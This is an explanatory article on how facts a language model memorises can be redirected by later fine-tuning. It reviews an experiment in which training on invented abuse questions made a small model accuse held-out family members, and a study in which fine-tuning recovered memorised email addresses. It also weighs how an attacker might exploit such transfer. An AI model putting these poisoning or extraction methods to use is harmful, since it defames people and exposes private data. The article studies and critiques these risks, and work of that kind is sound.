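# How facts a language model has memorised can be redirected to harmful uses, and what this means for fine-tuning, knowledge injection and unlearning

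## What does it mean for a language model to memorise a fact?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can learn a fact with one meaning and later reproduce it with another. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) had a small model memorise made-up pairs of names as "A is the mother of B", then briefly trained it on half of the pairs as "A is abusing B". When they asked whom the mothers in the other half were abusing, the model began to name their children, although no training text described those mothers as abusing anyone.

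Wu and colleagues, most of them at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany, presented the paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. The accusations take up a small part of it, and the rest concerns harmless facts and how to teach them to a model efficiently. Still, the result raises the possibility that a stored fact may be open to uses nobody had in mind when the model learned it, which would be a problem for anyone who adds knowledge to models or tries to remove it. How serious a problem depends on what it means for a model to have stored a fact, and on how anyone could tell.

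### Tokens, weights and training

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "persistent homology", a phrase from *Geometric Realizations of Capability Spaces of Large Models and Zigzag Persistent Homology* (2026), may become two tokens or several. The model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, based on the tokens so far. To write, it picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. The text it starts from is called the prompt, which can be an unfinished sentence such as "The capital of Canada is" or any question that a user types into a chatbot.

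Without access to a search engine or a database, a model can draw what it writes about Canada only from the prompt or from its weights. The weights are numbers, usually billions of them, that set how strongly each unit of the network acts on the next. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) describe models as storing a wide variety of facts in their weights, from the election of John Adams to the fact that doctors work in hospitals.

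Training sets the weights. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, a developer runs the model over billions or trillions of examples. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. At each point in a text, the training program compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and computes a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. A model that gives "Ottawa" a probability of 0.1 after "The capital of Canada is" incurs a penalty of 2.3. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty. By the time the probability reaches 0.9, the penalty has fallen to 0.1. This process encodes spelling, grammar and facts such as the capital of Canada in the weights.

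Unlike spelling, facts such as somebody's birthday or who their mother is follow no pattern. A model that has seen enough text can spell an unfamiliar word correctly, but it can only guess a birthday it has not learned from the training text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) derives a bound from this. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, we should expect a freshly pretrained model to invent an answer for at least 20% of birthdays. A model therefore cannot state such facts without some memorisation.

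Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as medical images or pairs of instructions and good replies. It usually changes the weights set during pretraining, so it can damage what the model learned earlier as well as add to it.

Rote memorisation means training a model on the same statements repeatedly until it reproduces them exactly. Developers mostly avoid this, and many go through their data only once or twice, because heavy repetition is thought to produce models that can recite and do little else. Wu and colleagues trained a model on a hundred statements about who wrote which invented book, then gave it the opening of each statement to complete. It completed 48% of them correctly after three passes through the statements and all of them after six.

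### Fact triples and the questions that ask for them

Researchers commonly write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, where the relation is the link the fact asserts between the other two. The fact that Miles Davis played the trumpet becomes (Miles Davis, plays the instrument, trumpet), and Hernandez and colleagues give (Carol Jantsch, plays the instrument, tuba) as another example of the same relation. The order is a convention that varies, so readers need to check it. Hernandez and colleagues put the city first in (Rome, is-capital-of, Italy), while *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) puts it last in (Canada, has_capital, Ottawa). Wu and colleagues use invented facts in their experiments, such as (Gene Finley, mother, Cody Ross), which means "Gene Finley's mother is Cody Ross".

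To ask a model for the object of a triple, an experimenter has to put the subject and the relation into words, and almost any relation can be worded in many ways. Wu and colleagues used twenty wordings for each relation. They wrote one themselves and had GPT-4 produce the others. The wordings for authors range from "Who wrote" to "The person who crafted". Some wordings don't fit their relation. Those for "mother" include a question about both parents and another about who "sired" the person, a word that would more naturally refer to the father.

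Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models on questions where the prompt contradicted what the model had memorised, for example about a country's capital. Rephrasing the question alone changed how often a model relied on its memory by up to 80 percentage points. Even without a contradiction, a model may hold a fact and fail to produce it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that models encode rare facts at rates approaching those for popular ones, and that the difficulty lies in recalling them. So "the model has memorised this fact" is always shorthand for something like "the model gives this object in response to these prompts", and a failure to answer is weak evidence that the fact is absent.

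### Measuring recall

The simplest measure is generation accuracy. The experimenter gives the model a prompt, lets it write a few dozen tokens, and checks whether the right answer appears anywhere in the output. The score is the share of facts the model gets right. Wu and colleagues let the model write 50 tokens and had it choose the most likely token at each step, so that the same prompt always gives the same output. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) instead allows for chance by putting each fact into 21 wordings and sampling ten outputs for each. A fact scores 0.5 if the right answer appears in 105 of the 210 outputs.

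Multiple choice is an easier test because the model only has to recognise the answer, not produce it. Wu and colleagues also offered the model a hundred candidate names per fact, and *How to inject knowledge efficiently?* (2025) counts a fact as memorised if the model picks the right option. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found that models do well on questions asked in the reverse direction when they choose among options, but struggle when they have to write the answer themselves.

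Object probability is a finer measure. It is the probability that the model assigns to the right name as the immediate continuation of the prompt. Since a name often consists of several tokens, one multiplies the probability of the first token by the probability of each later token, given the ones before it. For a prompt *p* and an object *o* made up of *n* tokens:

$$P(o \mid p) = P(o_1 \mid p) \times \prod_{i=2}^{n} P(o_i \mid p, o_1, \dots, o_{i-1})$$

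Suppose that "Cody Ross" consists of the tokens "Cody" and "Ross". After "Gene Finley's mother is", the model gives "Cody" a probability of 0.6, and after "Cody" it gives "Ross" 0.9. The object probability is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. This formula gives long names lower probabilities (five tokens at 0.9 each make only 0.59), so comparisons between relations with short objects and relations with long ones need care.

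Generation accuracy and object probability can differ widely. With the hundred invented books, the model completed 48% of the statements after three passes, but the average object probability was only 0.12. The gap was larger when Wu and colleagues prompted a model that had memorised the facts with only the subject's name. Averaged over five training runs, it scored 1.00 on generation accuracy and 0.00 on object probability. The format of the training statements probably explains this more simply than Wu and colleagues' suggestion that the model is less confident without a meaningful question. Each statement consisted of the subject, an invented symbol standing for the relation, and the object. Given the subject alone, the model most likely writes the symbol and then the object. Generation accuracy counts that as correct, but object probability is measured only immediately after the prompt,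 where the symbol appears.

In the same table, Wu and colleagues report results for prompts that had nothing to do with the facts: a subject's name followed by small talk about the weather or weekend plans. After the model was fine-tuned on ordinary, harmless questions, its output contained the memorised object in 26% of these cases. A model can evidently produce the memorised object because the subject's name is in the prompt, whatever the question. Generation accuracy on any particular question, including a harmful one, therefore means little until it is compared with the figure for small talk.

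### Held-out facts and invented people

If someone trains a model on "A is abusing B" and the model then repeats it, the model has only learned one more sentence. To test whether the new relation spreads to other facts, experimenters hold out some facts that the model has memorised, leaving them out of the second training. Wu and colleagues typically had the model memorise a hundred facts for each relation, used fifty in the second training and tested on the other fifty. The second training never put the two names in a held-out pair together, so the model has to draw on the memorised pair to answer about them under the new relation. Wu and colleagues also held out some wordings, to see whether the model had attached the facts to the meaning of a question or only to one string of words.

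Researchers invent people for a similar reason. A model that correctly names the author of a famous novel may have learned this in pretraining, in which case its answer is not evidence of what it learned in the experiment. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for names that resemble real ones but belong to nobody, and paired them at random with real names from an existing collection of facts. For example, the invented country of Kalindor was given Nowy Targ, a town in Poland, as its capital. Because the pairing is random, the model cannot guess the real name from the sound of the invented one. Inventing the facts also avoids making accusations against a real family. The drawback is that a fact that appears in training twenty times in identical form, and nowhere else, may behave differently from one that appears in hundreds of different texts.

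### Adding, replacing and removing facts

Knowledge injection means adding facts to a model by changing its weights, through fine-tuning or direct editing. Typing a fact into the prompt does not count, because it leaves the weights unchanged.

*The Tokens Remember* (2026) defines model editing as replacing a single fact (s, r, o) with another, (s, r, o\*), while aiming to leave unrelated behaviour unchanged. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes editing as attractive because it can change specific facts locally without retraining the model.

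Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer produces chosen knowledge. Ideally, the model then behaves as if it had never been trained on that knowledge. After unlearning a triple (s, r, o), the model should no longer produce o when a prompt expresses s and r.

### False new relations and new routes to true facts

Redirecting a memorised fact can cause harm in two ways. One is by creating a false relation, as in the example of the mother and her child. The model takes two names that really are paired, at least in the invented world of the experiment, and produces an untrue and harmful claim about them. The harm comes from the new link between the names, which the second training supplied, and not from revealing a secret.

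Training can instead create a new route to a true fact, so that a model discloses stored information in response to requests that did not elicit it before. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied names and email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of a failed energy company's internal mail. They took models that had learned the addresses and trained them further on unrelated text until they gave fewer of the addresses when asked. They then fine-tuned them on the models' own guesses at addresses, without supplying any genuine ones. Across six models, the share of target addresses the models returned rose by 6 to 21 percentage points.

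Some of that recovery could be skilled guessing, since a work address often follows from a name, and recovery weakened sharply when Li and colleagues used random pairings. But they also applied an identical fine-tuning update to two matched models. Recovery rose from 42% to 63% in the model that had seen the target addresses and did not rise in the one that hadn't, so earlier exposure evidently mattered. Li and colleagues add that a low score before fine-tuning shows neither that the model had lost the addresses nor that it had kept them intact.

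*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) calls it well established that fine-tuning can bring out memorised training data, whereas the only direct evidence for harmful false relations is the small experiment by Wu and colleagues. The remedies also differ. Someone who wants to protect an email address can try to remove it from the model. Removing the fact that A is B's mother would also remove the material for the accusation, but the fact is harmless and there may be good reason to keep it.

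## How can a fact learned by rote be given a meaning later?

The accusation against the mothers depends on a more general effect, which Wu and colleagues studied mostly with harmless facts. For these, they first trained the model on names joined by a meaningless symbol, then trained it again with a real question, such as who somebody's mother is.

Facts that a model learns by repetition usually stay tied to their wording. *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) reports that after plain fine-tuning, a model recalls new facts in the format of the training text but fails on other phrasings and on questions that combine several facts. To fix this, the paper proposes following fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, on a varied set of questions. Wu and colleagues instead left ordinary wording out of the first stage, so that they could study memorising a pair separately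 from learning what the pair means.

### Memorising pairs without a meaning

The facts cover five relations: the author of a book, the capital of a country, the place where a person studied, a person's mother, and the kind of thing something is. Each relation has 100 invented facts and its own key token, which Wu and colleagues added to the model's vocabulary. They set each new token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the network, at random, so the token carried no meaning over from pretraining. The model then read statements such as "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross" and "Angela Becker [X] Lisa Medina" up to 20 times each.

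A model can learn from these statements that "Cody Ross" follows "Gene Finley [X]", but not whether Ross is Finley's mother, employer or neighbour.

Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba with about 1.5 billion weights. After memorisation, its answers to real questions, such as who wrote a particular invented book, contained the right name 36% of the time (a score of 0.36), up from zero before. Presumably the subject's name was enough to prompt the other name, so the scores that follow should be compared with 0.36 rather than zero.

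### Attaching a question

The second training reused some of the memorised facts, now written without the symbol as real questions and answers, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" followed by "Cody Ross". The training program computed the penalty only on the answer, so the model learned to answer the question rather than to write it.

In the standard version, Wu and colleagues trained the model for a single pass on 50 of the 100 facts for each relation, using one wording of the question. This took about 5,500 tokens across all five relations, compared with 100,000 for ten passes of memorisation. Accuracy on wordings absent from the training data rose to 0.76.

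They describe this figure as accuracy on unseen facts, but an appendix table lists it as accuracy on all 100 facts per relation, half of which were included in the second training. The discrepancy probably matters little, because a separate set of five runs, which appears to cover only held-out facts, gave an accuracy of 0.75.

Varying the number of facts and wordings in the second training gave the following accuracies, again averaged over the five relations and measured on new wordings:

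| Facts per relation | 1 wording | 2 wordings | 4 wordings | 8 wordings | 10 wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

A second wording helped far more than additional facts did. Accuracy was 0.88 with ten facts in two wordings and 0.79 with a hundred facts in one. This makes sense if the model already stores the names and the second training mainly has to teach it which questions they answer. Further passes did not help much either. With a hundred facts in one wording, accuracy was 0.79 after one pass and 0.76 after four.

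The method depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. When Wu and colleagues cut it to one eighth, accuracy on the new facts dropped from 0.98 to 0.07.

The results are weaker when measured by object probability, the probability the model gives to the right name immediately after the question. For held-out facts, the average rose from 0.18 to 0.79 when the question had the wording used in the second training, but only from 0 to 0.17 with new wordings. So the model often wrote the right name somewhere in its output, but seldom gave it a high probability of coming first when the question's wording was unfamiliar.

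There are at least two possible reasons. The model may start with a phrase such as "The author is" before giving the name, which would be harmless. Or it may recite the training statement, including the symbol, as it probably does when the prompt contains only the subject. Wu and colleagues do not report how often the symbol appeared in the model's answers.

### How much repetition, and how few examples

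For the author relation, they varied how long the model spent memorising the facts and how many of those facts the second training used. They always used one wording in the second training.

| Passes of memorisation | Facts in second training | Passes of second training | Accuracy, trained wording | Accuracy, new wordings | Object probability, new wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
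| 6 | 50 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 50 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 50 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 1 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 1 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.36 |

More memorisation led to better answers later. The model could complete every memorised statement after six passes, but further repetition still raised its accuracy on new wordings from 0.89 to 0.98. This suggests that testing whether a model can recite a fact perfectly does not measure how easily later training can attach a new question to it.

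In the last two rows, the model was trained on one question about one book, repeated eight times, and then named the right author for about three quarters of the questions in new wordings. That one question could not have taught it who wrote the ninety-nine other books, so those names must have come from memorisation.

But one example contains very little information about what the symbol means. It is equally compatible with "the symbol stands for authorship" and "when a question mentions one of these titles, give the name that goes with it". A model that had learned only the second rule would score just as well on this test.

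The author relation may also be an easy case. Its object probability on new wordings was 0.69 after 20 passes, while the average over all five relations was 0.17. If the author relation scored equally well in the averaged runs, the other four averaged only about 0.04. The runs may not be fully comparable, since the model may have learned the relations together in one case and separately in the other. Still, a gap between relations is plausible, because some of the others had poor questions, such as the oddly worded ones for "mother".

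Wu and colleagues repeated the standard version, with ten passes of memorisation, on eight models:

- Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion weights, and versions of the smallest and largest that Alibaba had further trained to follow instructions
- Llama2-7B and Llama3.2-1B, from Meta, with 7 billion and 1 billion weights
- Phi-4, from Microsoft, with 14.7 billion weights

All eight improved substantially on all three measures of recall after the second training. Longer memorisation also helped Llama2-7B. With a single author fact in the second training, its accuracy on new wordings was 0.44 after 5 passes of memorisation and 0.81 after 20. These seem to be the best scores from runs of up to 29 passes, so they are probably somewhat high.

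The effect is therefore not limited to one model, but all eight are small compared with current commercial systems. Wu and colleagues acknowledge in their July 2025 preprint that they tested only simple facts made up of a subject, a relation and an object. Most real knowledge comes with more context.

### What the symbol contributes

To test whether the key token matters, Wu and colleagues ran the experiment without it. The model memorised pairs of names with nothing between them, such as "Gene Finley Cody Ross". For held-out facts, the second training then raised the probability of the object only slightly with the trained wording, and not at all with new wordings. Accuracy followed the same pattern.

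This result suggests that something about sharing a marker across all facts of one kind helps the second training generalise to other facts of that kind. It counts against the simplest sceptical explanation, that a strong association between two names is enough, because bare pairs should then have worked about as well as pairs with a symbol.

They also tried an ordinary sentence in place of the symbol. The model memorised the facts in one meaningful wording, and the second training used another. The model could then answer held-out questions in the second wording, but it got worse at the first, and its accuracy on further wordings fell noticeably. The symbol almost entirely avoided this damage. With it, the model completed all the memorised statements before the second training and 99% of them afterwards. This is probably because ordinary questions don't contain the symbol, so training on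 them does little to change what the model writes after the symbol.

In a further experiment, Wu and colleagues took a model that had been through both stages and had it memorise another hundred facts per relation, using the same symbols. Without further training on questions, the model gave the right names a high probability when asked real questions about the new facts, both in the wording used in training and in other wordings.

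This is some of the best evidence for their interpretation. The second training could not have affected how the model stored the new facts, because the model had not yet seen them. It must have changed something more general, most likely the connection between the question and the symbol. The order of the stages also matters less than it first seems, because once a symbol has a meaning, facts the model later memorises with it can become answers to the question straight away.

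### Questions in other languages

If the model has connected the symbol to the meaning of a question, the language of the question should not matter much. Wu and colleagues ran the second training with ten English wordings and 50 facts per relation, then translated the test questions into German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. The model did well in all four languages, much better than on small talk in those languages. Object probability was highest in English, followed by Spanish, German, Japanese and Chinese.

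In these tests, however, the names stayed in English, so a Japanese question about Gene Finley still contained "Gene Finley" exactly as it appeared in the memorised statement. When the researchers translated the names too, the model could no longer recall the facts.

The two results are consistent if the model can recognise the same question in several languages, which it would have learned to do in pretraining, while the fact remains attached to one spelling of a name. A prompt can use a new relation to retrieve a memorised fact in a language that the second training never used, but only if the prompt contains the name in the form that the model memorised.

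### What changes inside the model

Wu and colleagues also looked for signs of the change in the network itself. When a model reaches the end of a prompt, its last layer holds a long list of numbers, from which it calculates the probability of each possible next token. One can treat this list as an arrow in a space with many dimensions and compare two prompts by the angle between their arrows. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

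$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

It equals 1 if the arrows *u* and *v* point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

They first compared prompts that consisted of a subject and its symbol, such as "Gene Finley [X]". For each relation *r* in the set *R*, they calculated the average similarity between prompts of that relation and the average similarity between those prompts and the prompts of other relations. The difference, averaged over the relations, measures how clearly the relations form separate clusters:

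$$\Delta\text{CosSim} = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{r \in R} \text{Sim}_{\text{in}}(r) - \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{r \in R} \text{Sim}_{\text{out}}(r)$$

The separation was 0.058 in the original model, 0.116 after two passes of memorisation, 0.191 after twenty and 0.258 after the second training. So facts of the same kind became more alike inside the model even during memorisation, when their symbol still meant nothing.

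Some of this grouping would appear however little the model understood, because each relation has its own symbol and the researchers compare the prompts at that symbol. For prompts with only the subject's name, separation rose from 0.051 to 0.086 during memorisation and then fell to 0.074. The grouping therefore seems to depend mainly on what follows the name.

They also compared prompts ending in the symbol with real questions. The prompts' average similarity to questions in new wordings rose from 0.58 before the second training to 0.71 after it, while their similarity to small talk stayed at 0.50. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model has reinterpreted the symbol as having the meaning of the question.

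That may be right, but the evidence is correlational, because nobody altered the internal state to see whether the answers changed. Also, because the last layer determines the next token, two prompts that lead the model to predict the same name will tend to have similar last-layer states, whatever the reason for the prediction. The rise in similarity may therefore partly be a second measurement of the improvement in recall.

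The language tests add another reason for caution, because the transfer can apparently work without a rise in similarity. Similarity between the symbol and German questions rose from 0.61 to 0.88, but for Chinese questions it went from 0.31 to 0.29, although the model answered them well.

### An understood relation or a loose tie between names?

To check that the results did not depend on luck, Wu and colleagues ran the experiment with five random seeds, which vary the random elements of training. The scores after the second training varied little between runs, with standard deviations of 0.04 or less. They also tested the averages against the 1% expected from guessing at random among a hundred names, and accuracy on real questions was far higher.

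But a model that has memorised the names can easily score above 1%, so the scores for small talk are a better comparison. In each cell of the table, the first number is the score after memorisation and the second is the score after the second training.

| Prompt | Generation accuracy | Multiple choice | Object probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question in the trained wording | 0.52 → 0.95 | 0.70 → 0.90 | 0.17 → 0.77 |
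| Question in new wordings | 0.38 → 0.75 | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.01 → 0.18 |
| Small talk | 0.03 → 0.26 | 0.17 → 0.21 | 0.00 → 0.00 |

Generation accuracy rose by 37 percentage points on questions in new wordings and by 23 points on small talk, which the second training never used. On the least favourable reading, more than half of the improvement on the questions could come from the model becoming more likely to write the second name wherever the first appears. Wu and colleagues mention side effects and "spurious memorization patterns" as possible causes. Elsewhere they write that performance on unrelated prompts does not change, but this is true only of object probability.

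Object probability is not enough to answer this question, because the small-talk prompts end with sentences such as "I hope you are having a great day!", and a stranger's name is an unlikely next word after that even if the model associates the two names very strongly.

Multiple choice avoids this problem because it only compares the hundred candidate names with one another. Here the score rose by 4 points for small talk and by 22 for questions in new wordings. I give this measure the most weight of the three, and it supports Wu and colleagues, because the second training helped with real questions beyond any general effect it had on text containing the name.

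Small talk is a weak comparison, though, because the subject's name is in a different position. The small-talk prompts start with the name and continue for several sentences, while most of the real questions have it at or near the end. A model may fail to produce the second name after small talk simply because the first name is so far back.

Wu and colleagues' definition of success calls for a harder test. In their sense, a model generalises if it retrieves any fact of a relation in response to any wording of that relation. As a control, it should not retrieve the fact in response to questions about a different relation. One could check this for Gene Finley by asking where Finley studied and seeing whether the model answers "Cody Ross". For the five harmless relations, they report only the small-talk test. Their results therefore leave open whether the model has learned that Cody Ross is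 Gene Finley's mother, or only that "Cody Ross" is a good answer to questions about Gene Finley. If it has learned only that the name is a good answer, it might also name Cody Ross when asked whom Finley is abusing, without any training on accusations.

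## What happened when the new relation was harmful?

Wu and colleagues put questions about abuse to a model that had memorised family ties, but only in an experiment that also trained the model on accusations. They describe this experiment in two paragraphs, a chart and a short appendix. It followed the same plan as the experiment on harmless facts, except for one change to the first stage.

### From family tie to accusation

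Wu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-1.5B, as they had for most of the harmless runs. The model memorised 100 invented facts for each of the same five relations. This time, they joined the names in each pair with an ordinary sentence instead of a meaningless symbol, so the model learned each pair together with its true relation.

Wu and colleagues then gave each relation a harmful counterpart, with ten wordings for training and ten for testing. For "mother", the counterpart was abuse. If the memorised fact was "A is the mother of B", the intended answer to "A is abusing who?" was "B". The second round of training used one harmful wording and 50 of the 100 facts, and ran for up to five passes over the data. They tested the model on the other 50 facts, using the ten harmful test wordings and ten ordinary questions about the original relation.

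The researchers report that before the second training, the model did well on the original questions and poorly on the harmful ones. During the five passes, it began to answer harmful questions about the 50 untouched pairs with the names it had memorised, while still answering the original questions correctly.

Wu and colleagues present these results only as curves, with no numbers in the text or in a table. The curves establish that the harmful answers spread, but not how often the model gave them. The main chart's axis is labelled "accuracy", which could mean accuracy at choosing from a list of names or at writing an answer freely. The researchers repeated the harmless experiment with five random seeds but do not report repeating the harmful one.

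Each curve also averages five relations, and abuse is the only harmful relation the paper spells out. It is not obvious what would count as a harmful relation between a country and its capital, or whether it would hurt anyone. The average could be high even if abuse transferred weakly. If the other four relations transferred perfectly and abuse did not transfer at all, the average would still be 0.8.

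It is not even clear who is accused of abusing whom. In their description of the experiment, the mother is the abuser, but the wordings they list for this relation all start with the child. For example, "Gene Finley is the child of" should be completed with "Cody Ross", the mother. If the harmful questions kept this order, the answer to "Gene Finley is abusing who?" accuses a child of abusing his or her mother. If the questions started with the mother, the model had to recall the memorised pair backwards, which is much harder for language models. The transfer apparently worked well, so the child-first order seems more likely.

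### Two questions with the same answer

Wu and colleagues call the result "dual generalization", meaning that the model keeps its original, benign interpretation of the facts but can also interpret and apply them harmfully. They argue that this would make tampering hard to notice. Someone who tested the model by asking about people's mothers would get the right answers and might conclude that nothing was wrong.

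The accusation appears only when someone asks about abuse. It is reasonable to worry that casual checks could miss it, but most ordinary users would not see it either.

The coexistence is less surprising than the term suggests, because both questions have the same answer. If someone trains a model to give Paris as the capital of Germany, the new answer competes with Berlin, and the model may lose the old one. Training on accusations creates no such competition, because "Cody Ross" was the right answer to the original question about Gene Finley and is also the answer that the second training rewards.

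Wu and colleagues measured the similarity between the model's internal states only for harmless relations. Their claim that two interpretations coexist in the model's "representations" is therefore an inference from its answers, and a single strong association between two names could produce the same answers.

Another result from Wu and colleagues makes it harder to explain why the original answers survived. When they replaced the symbol with an ordinary sentence in the harmless experiment, training on a second wording damaged the model's performance on the first. The harmful experiment had almost the same design, with the same model, an ordinary sentence in the first stage, and one new wording for 50 facts in the second. Yet the model apparently still answered the original questions well. Wu and colleagues do not discuss the difference.

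One possible explanation is that the original answers did become less accurate, but not enough to stop Wu and colleagues from describing them as correct. Without figures, a fall in accuracy from 1.00 to 0.80 could fit that description. Multiple-choice accuracy could also miss some of the damage. If the probability of the right name drops from 0.9 to 0.3, that name may still be the most likely of a hundred candidates, and the accuracy would not change.

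It is also possible that training on a question about abuse really does less damage than training on a rewording of the original question. The model probably has similar internal states for two questions about authorship, so training on one may disturb the other, whereas its internal state for a question about abuse is further away. If this is right, an attacker could add a harmful relation with less visible damage than a developer would cause by adding a harmless paraphrase. Wu and colleagues could test this by running both kinds of second training from the same memorised model and reporting all three measures of recall.

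The ordinary sentence already had a meaning, so much of the evidence about how a meaningless symbol acquires one does not apply directly to the harmful experiment. But real facts also come in ordinary sentences, so in this respect the harmful experiment is closer to everyday training than the harmless ones.

### Did the model learn anything about mothers?

The question "A is abusing who?" presupposes that A is abusing somebody, so the answer is only a name. If Wu and colleagues calculated the penalty as they did for the harmless facts, it applied only to the answer, so the second training taught the model to write "B" after such a question, but not to write that A was abusing anyone.

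They do not report how the model answers when someone asks whether A is abusing B, or asks for a short description of A. Failures on these tests would be more worrying, because a model that introduces an accusation itself is more dangerous than one that completes an accusation already in the question.

The answers that the model did give have at least three possible explanations. The model may have learned from the 50 examples that mothers abuse their children, and applied this to the other mothers. It may simply repeat the associated name whatever the question. Or it may have learned to answer questions about abuse with the associated name, regardless of how the two people are related.

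Asking about a harmless third relation that neither stage of training covered, such as who taught A to swim, would help to separate these explanations. Wu and colleagues report no such control. The charts of the harmful experiment also leave out the small talk that served as a weak comparison in the harmless runs. The only additional prompt they include is the subject's name alone, which is just a cue to continue the memorised sentence.

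The labels on the main chart's vertical axis start at 0.4. If none of the curves is cut off at the bottom, the model already gave the memorised name for roughly 40% or more of the harmful questions before it had seen any accusations. That is close to the scores on new wordings at the same stage of the harmless runs, which would fit the idea that a question about A is often enough to prompt B, whatever the question is.

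It is only a hint, because Wu and colleagues describe the initial scores on harmful questions as low, and the chart may not show the full range. The later rise is inconclusive too. In the harmless runs, the second training made the model write the memorised name more often even after small talk, and some of the rise on harmful questions may be the same side effect.

The table below shows how further tests could distinguish the three explanations, assuming the second training covers only accusations against half of the mothers.

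| Test | The model has linked motherhood to abuse | Questions about abuse call for the associated name | The model repeats the name whatever the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whom an untouched mother is abusing | Her child | Her child | Her child |
| Ask who taught her to swim | No preference for her child | No preference for her child | Her child |
| Ask whom a former student is abusing, when the model has memorised only where that person studied | No preference for the university | The university | The university |

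Wu and colleagues ran only the test in the top row, where all three explanations predict the same answer. The test in the bottom row would need no new facts, because their dataset already includes Clara Bellmont, who studied at Redwood University. If the model answered that Clara Bellmont was abusing Redwood University, it would be hard to argue that the model had learned something about mothers.

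The second training also needs a control, such as another copy of the memorised model that is trained on 50 harmless statements like "A is having lunch with B" and then asked about abuse. If accusations increased as much as they did after training on abuse, the harmful content would not explain the increase. The explanation would be that further training on pairs of names makes the model more likely to produce those names, including in answer to loaded questions.

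Who is at risk of a false accusation depends on which explanation is right. If the model has learned a link between motherhood and abuse, the link could extend to mothers it learned about elsewhere, but would not affect colleagues or teachers. If the model tends to repeat associated names, this would affect any strongly memorised pair, whatever their relation, but the effect might disappear when the model has learned many names connected with the same person.

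### What an attacker would gain

An attacker who can fine-tune a model on 50 false accusations can usually fine-tune it on 100, so they could train it on every false statement directly instead of relying on transfer.

In this experiment, transfer saved half of the statements. In general, if an attacker wants a model to produce *N* false statements and training on *k* of them is enough, the share saved is

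$$1 - \frac{k}{N}$$

With *k* = 50 and *N* = 100, this is 50%. The practical saving is tiny. In the harmless runs, training on half the facts instead of all of them cut the second stage from 11,000 tokens to 5,500 across all five relations. Once an attacker has a list of names, a short script can insert them into as many false sentences as needed.

The saving would matter more if *k* stayed small while *N* grew. In Wu and colleagues' harmless runs, a single question about a book worked after the model had memorised the facts with the symbol. If a single accusation worked as well, the attacker would need 99% fewer statements. However, Wu and colleagues report no harmful run with fewer than 50 facts.

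Transfer might also make answers more accurate when someone rewords the question. For harmless facts, Wu and colleagues compared their two-stage method with ordinary fine-tuning on all 100 facts per relation. After ten passes in one wording, ordinary fine-tuning reached an accuracy of 0.52 on new wordings. The two-stage method reached 0.76 with a similar number of training tokens. However, ordinary fine-tuning with ten wordings reached 0.91 after only one pass.

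That last figure matters because an attacker could easily have a chatbot write the wordings. Training the model directly on ten wordings took 239,000 tokens, more than twice as many as the two-stage runs but still very little text by the standards of model training. The experiments included no equivalent comparison for harmful statements, so there is no evidence that transfer works better than direct training for an attacker.

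Training on only 50 of the accusations probably doesn't make the attack easier to hide either. Direct training on all 100 would also reward the names that answer the original questions, so there is no obvious reason it would damage those answers more. A company that screens fine-tuning data for accusations would have a good chance of noticing either 50 or 100 of them. The attack would be substantially harder to spot only if it used far fewer.

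Direct training cannot easily reach people the attacker has never heard of. With transfer, the second name comes from facts the model has already memorised, so an attacker who knows a few dozen family ties could, in principle, make the model produce accusations involving many other families. This seems to be the most important potential advantage of transfer, and the number of statements saved does not measure it.

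This attack would mainly suit someone who wanted to discredit a model or cause indiscriminate harm. Someone with a particular victim in mind would get a more reliable result by putting that person's name in the training data. The experiment falls well short of demonstrating an attack on unknown people, because Wu and colleagues deliberately taught the model all 100 pairs in identical form. They suggest that attackers could misuse knowledge from pretraining in the same way, but did not test this with harmful relations.

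### A deliberate design and a small model

In an appendix about reasoning, Wu and colleagues also suggest that a memorised fact can be "inadvertently repurposed" to support a potentially harmful relation during the second training.

The harmful experiment does not show that this can happen by accident. The researchers deliberately wrote harmful questions, trained the model on them, and tested it with more questions of the same kind. They did not directly teach the model the accusations about the other 50 pairs, but they designed the experiment to look for them. To show that it can happen by accident, they would have to find harmful answers after training on data that nobody had chosen for that purpose. The two experiments that follow their remark concern reversed questions and chains of facts, and neither includes a harmful relation.

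Wu and colleagues describe the risk more cautiously in some places than in others. Their abstract for a July 2025 workshop refers to "emerging risks related to semantic manipulation", and the abstract of their conference paper mentions "possible risks", but the section on the harmful experiment calls the finding "a concrete security vulnerability". The caption for this experiment is identical in the preprint and the conference version, and it mentions no control with a third relation. "Possible risks" is the better description of the evidence.

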